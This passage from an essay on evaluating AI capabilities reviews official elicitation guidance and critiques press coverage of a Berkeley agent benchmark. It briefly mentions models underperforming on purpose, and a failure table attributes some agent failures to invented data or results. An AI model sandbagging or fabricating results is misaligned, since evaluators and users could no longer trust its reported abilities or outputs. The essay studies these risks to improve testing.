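The table concerns a single task. Generalizing from one task to a whole kind of task, such as from 20 contracts to "legal work", requires a random sample of that kind of work, or at least a good reason to think the chosen items are typical.

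### What official guidance asks for

Several institutions have published guidance on eliciting what a model can do. Most of it concerns dangerous abilities, where the worst mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. Anyone who writes that AI cannot do a task risks the same mistake, so the guidance applies well here too.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist its researchers follow. It advises them to set a baseline, run a small pilot study and keep test answers from leaking into the material used for tuning. They should also find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. UK AISI presents this as best practice, but says the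 norms for the more intuitive parts are still changing. It encourages others to adopt similar practices but can't require them to.

METR (2024) offers an example protocol for testing whether AI agents have dangerous abilities to act on their own, and suggests that its elicitation guidelines could help with any test that depends on what a model can do. According to METR's summary, the guidelines set out priorities for approximating an agent's full potential and checks that the test is valid. These too are only advice. METR labels the collection version 0.1 and expects it to contain many bugs and mistakes.

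The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted practices for automated benchmark testing of language models, in a document called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. A companion publication, AI 800-3, aims to make benchmark results more statistically valid, according to NIST's *New Report*.

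An international network of government AI institutes has also issued advice on automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice does not cover how to interpret results, which is the step where evaluators go from a failed test to a claim about AI. It also does not cover tests of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST and METR, among others.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes furthest. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most powerful models. Those who sign it commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate serious risks. They also commit to keeping the risk of underestimating a model low, including the risk that it underperforms on purpose, and to matching what a realistic attacker could get out of it. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires these developers to evaluate their models whether or not they sign.

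So the only binding duty here applies to a few large developers and concerns serious risks. No text requires a university researcher or a journalist to look for a better setup before writing that AI can't do something. Journals could require this of researchers by adopting a rule like the one for VERSIO-AI's core items.

### Berkeley's test of AI on job tasks

In July 2026 The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* reported that AI models score below 25% on job tasks in more than 50 industries. PYMNTS covered the same research under a similar headline, *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Both stories are about *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built at the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 250 experts from 55 fields.

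Each task comes from a project a professional had already completed, such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual report into structured data. The agent works on a remote computer and must hand in a finished product. The published results cover 152 public tasks and 17 models from 11 developers, including some of the strongest models then on sale. The table shows the best result for nine models. The other eight completed between 5.9% and 14.1% of the tasks.

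| Model | Best scaffold for it | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 24.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 20.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenClaw | 12.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Grok CLI | 6.6% |

#### How good the test was

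This is a much better test than most. Professionals had already done the work, so the tasks are possible. Engineers tried each task, and other experts reviewed the reference answers and the pass marks. Ordinary code grades about 93% of the task types, and an AI judge grades the rest by answering narrow yes-or-no questions. All agents had a command line and tools for operating a desktop. They had five hours per task, and only 3.8% of runs reached that limit. Even if all of those runs had succeeded, the average pass rate would have risen by less than four points.

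The setups were probably not the best possible, though. Sun and colleagues conclude from results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. But in the same study, GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the tasks in Codex, 11.8% in the team's own scaffold and 20.5% in OpenClaw. That 13-point spread is nearly as large as the 17-point spread between the best and worst models in OpenClaw. The main results don't list reasoning settings, and only some setups had three runs per task.

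The failures also include some that a better setup might prevent. AI models sorted the failed runs of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Lack of expert knowledge | 25% |
| Gave up or left work unfinished | 17% |
| Wrong output format or location | 10% |
| Bugs in the agent's work | 8% |
| Invented data or results | 6% |
| Trouble operating the screen | 4% |

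By this count, a lack of domain knowledge caused only a quarter of the failures, though Sun and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. Giving up, wrong formats and trouble with the screen together caused 31%. A scaffold that keeps the agent working and checks its files before it finishes could plausibly make some of those runs succeed.

#### What the headlines got wrong

"Score below 25%" mixes up two measures. The 24.0% is the share of tasks that an agent completed in full. The benchmark also gives a score with partial credit, and the best average on that measure was 45.8%. Which measure is more relevant depends on whether partly finished work is useful. A client may have no use for a half-finished circuit board, but half a literature search could save someone a day.

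The experts chose long, complex projects, many of which had taken them days or weeks, and the benchmark excludes small tasks by design, so the phrase "3 out of 4 real job tasks" misleadingly suggests a sample of ordinary work. The public set is also harder than the full collection of 1,490 tasks, because it contains all of the most difficult group. Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate when Sun and colleagues ran it on the full collection.

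The claim "far from human level" requires a human score for comparison, and the results table has none. The professionals finished the original projects, but nobody reports how many would have passed these graders within five hours. The tasks do cover "more than 50 industries", but 152 tasks across 55 fields average fewer than three each, far too few to judge AI in any one field.

PYMNTS quotes Yiyou Sun telling FrontierNews.ai that the team built the exam to check predictions that AI agents will surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The results are good evidence that the agents tested in mid-2026 had not reached that level. They can't settle a prediction about 2027, particularly when scores are rising this fast.

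#### Later scores

| Version of the exam | Best agent | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 152 tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% |
| Later leaderboard, 147 tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% |
| Version 1.1, 122 tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon in the Berkeley team's scaffold | 45.9% |

The second row comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* and the third from its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which showed these scores in November 2026. Snorkel AI helps fund the benchmark. Part of the rise comes from the change of tasks. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which appear on both leaderboards, scored 5 and 8 points higher on version 1.1. The fairest comparison is therefore between the first two rows, which show a gain of about 14 points within a few months.

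The newer leaderboard also shows how badly a weak setup could mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users get, completed 5.7% of the tasks with reasoning turned off. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol completed 30.3% at maximum reasoning.

The original evidence supports the headline "Best of 17 AI models fully completed 24% of 152 complex computer tasks in mid-2026 test." An editor who ran the story in December would have to add that newer models have since reached 38% on nearly the same number of tasks. The strongest negative finding is that no setup in the paper completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. This fits the fourth conclusion in the table above, as long as it is reported with its date. The later leaderboards give only overall results, so they don't show how many of those 38 tasks the newest models can do.

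### Whether thorough testing costs too much

One run of a leading agent on one of the Berkeley tasks costs $3 to $10 on average. For the main agents with known costs, running one setup on all the public tasks cost between $87 and $2,402. Other tests cost far more. ARC Prize puts the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard setup at $26,000, which few university departments could pay for a single result.

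But a better setup doesn't always cost more. Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, which used the developer's memory features and slightly less reasoning, cost only $19,000. In the Berkeley test, Composer 2.5 in Cursor completed 20.4% of the tasks for $87, while Fable 5 in Claude Code completed 22.0% for $2,402. On the later leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol reached 32.2% for $318, and Opus 5.5 reached 38.2% for $1,340.

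Testers can also use a random sample of tasks. Forty tasks from a set like Berkeley's would cost $120 to $400 per model, or $360 to $1,200 for three models. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish a success rate near zero from one near 40%, which is precise enough for many claims.

Cost is a good reason to run a small test, but it doesn't justify a conclusion about all of AI, since testers can limit their conclusion to the models they tested at no extra cost. The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A blogger who is wrong about AI and crosswords does little damage, but a government needs far better evidence before it decides that no model can help with a cyberattack.

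### When to measure typical use instead

Whether AI *can* do a task is a question about the best case. Some researchers object that best-case tests make AI look too good, because few people will ever use a model with the best prompt, an expensive plan and a carefully built scaffold. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a best-case score as what users can expect, but a weaker objection to a test of what AI can do. The people in a comparison should also be tested at their best. If engineers spend a week improving an agent's setup, it would be unfair to compare it with a professional who had ten minutes and no reference books.

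A test should measure typical use when the decision depends on what ordinary users will get, as with the health agency described earlier. A school that plans to give pupils a chatbot should also measure how often the chatbot fails on repeated attempts, because a best-case test tends to hide those failures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises the issue of agents' reliability.

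A tester can also measure what a particular group of users could get a model to do. UK AISI does this for attackers, who differ in their knowledge of the subject, their skill with prompts and scaffolds, and the computing power they can afford. A law firm could do the same for its own staff by giving the model the firm's documents and the prompts that a lawyer might write after a day of training. If the model failed, the firm would have a good reason not to buy it that year, and could say so without claiming anything about what AI can do elsewhere.
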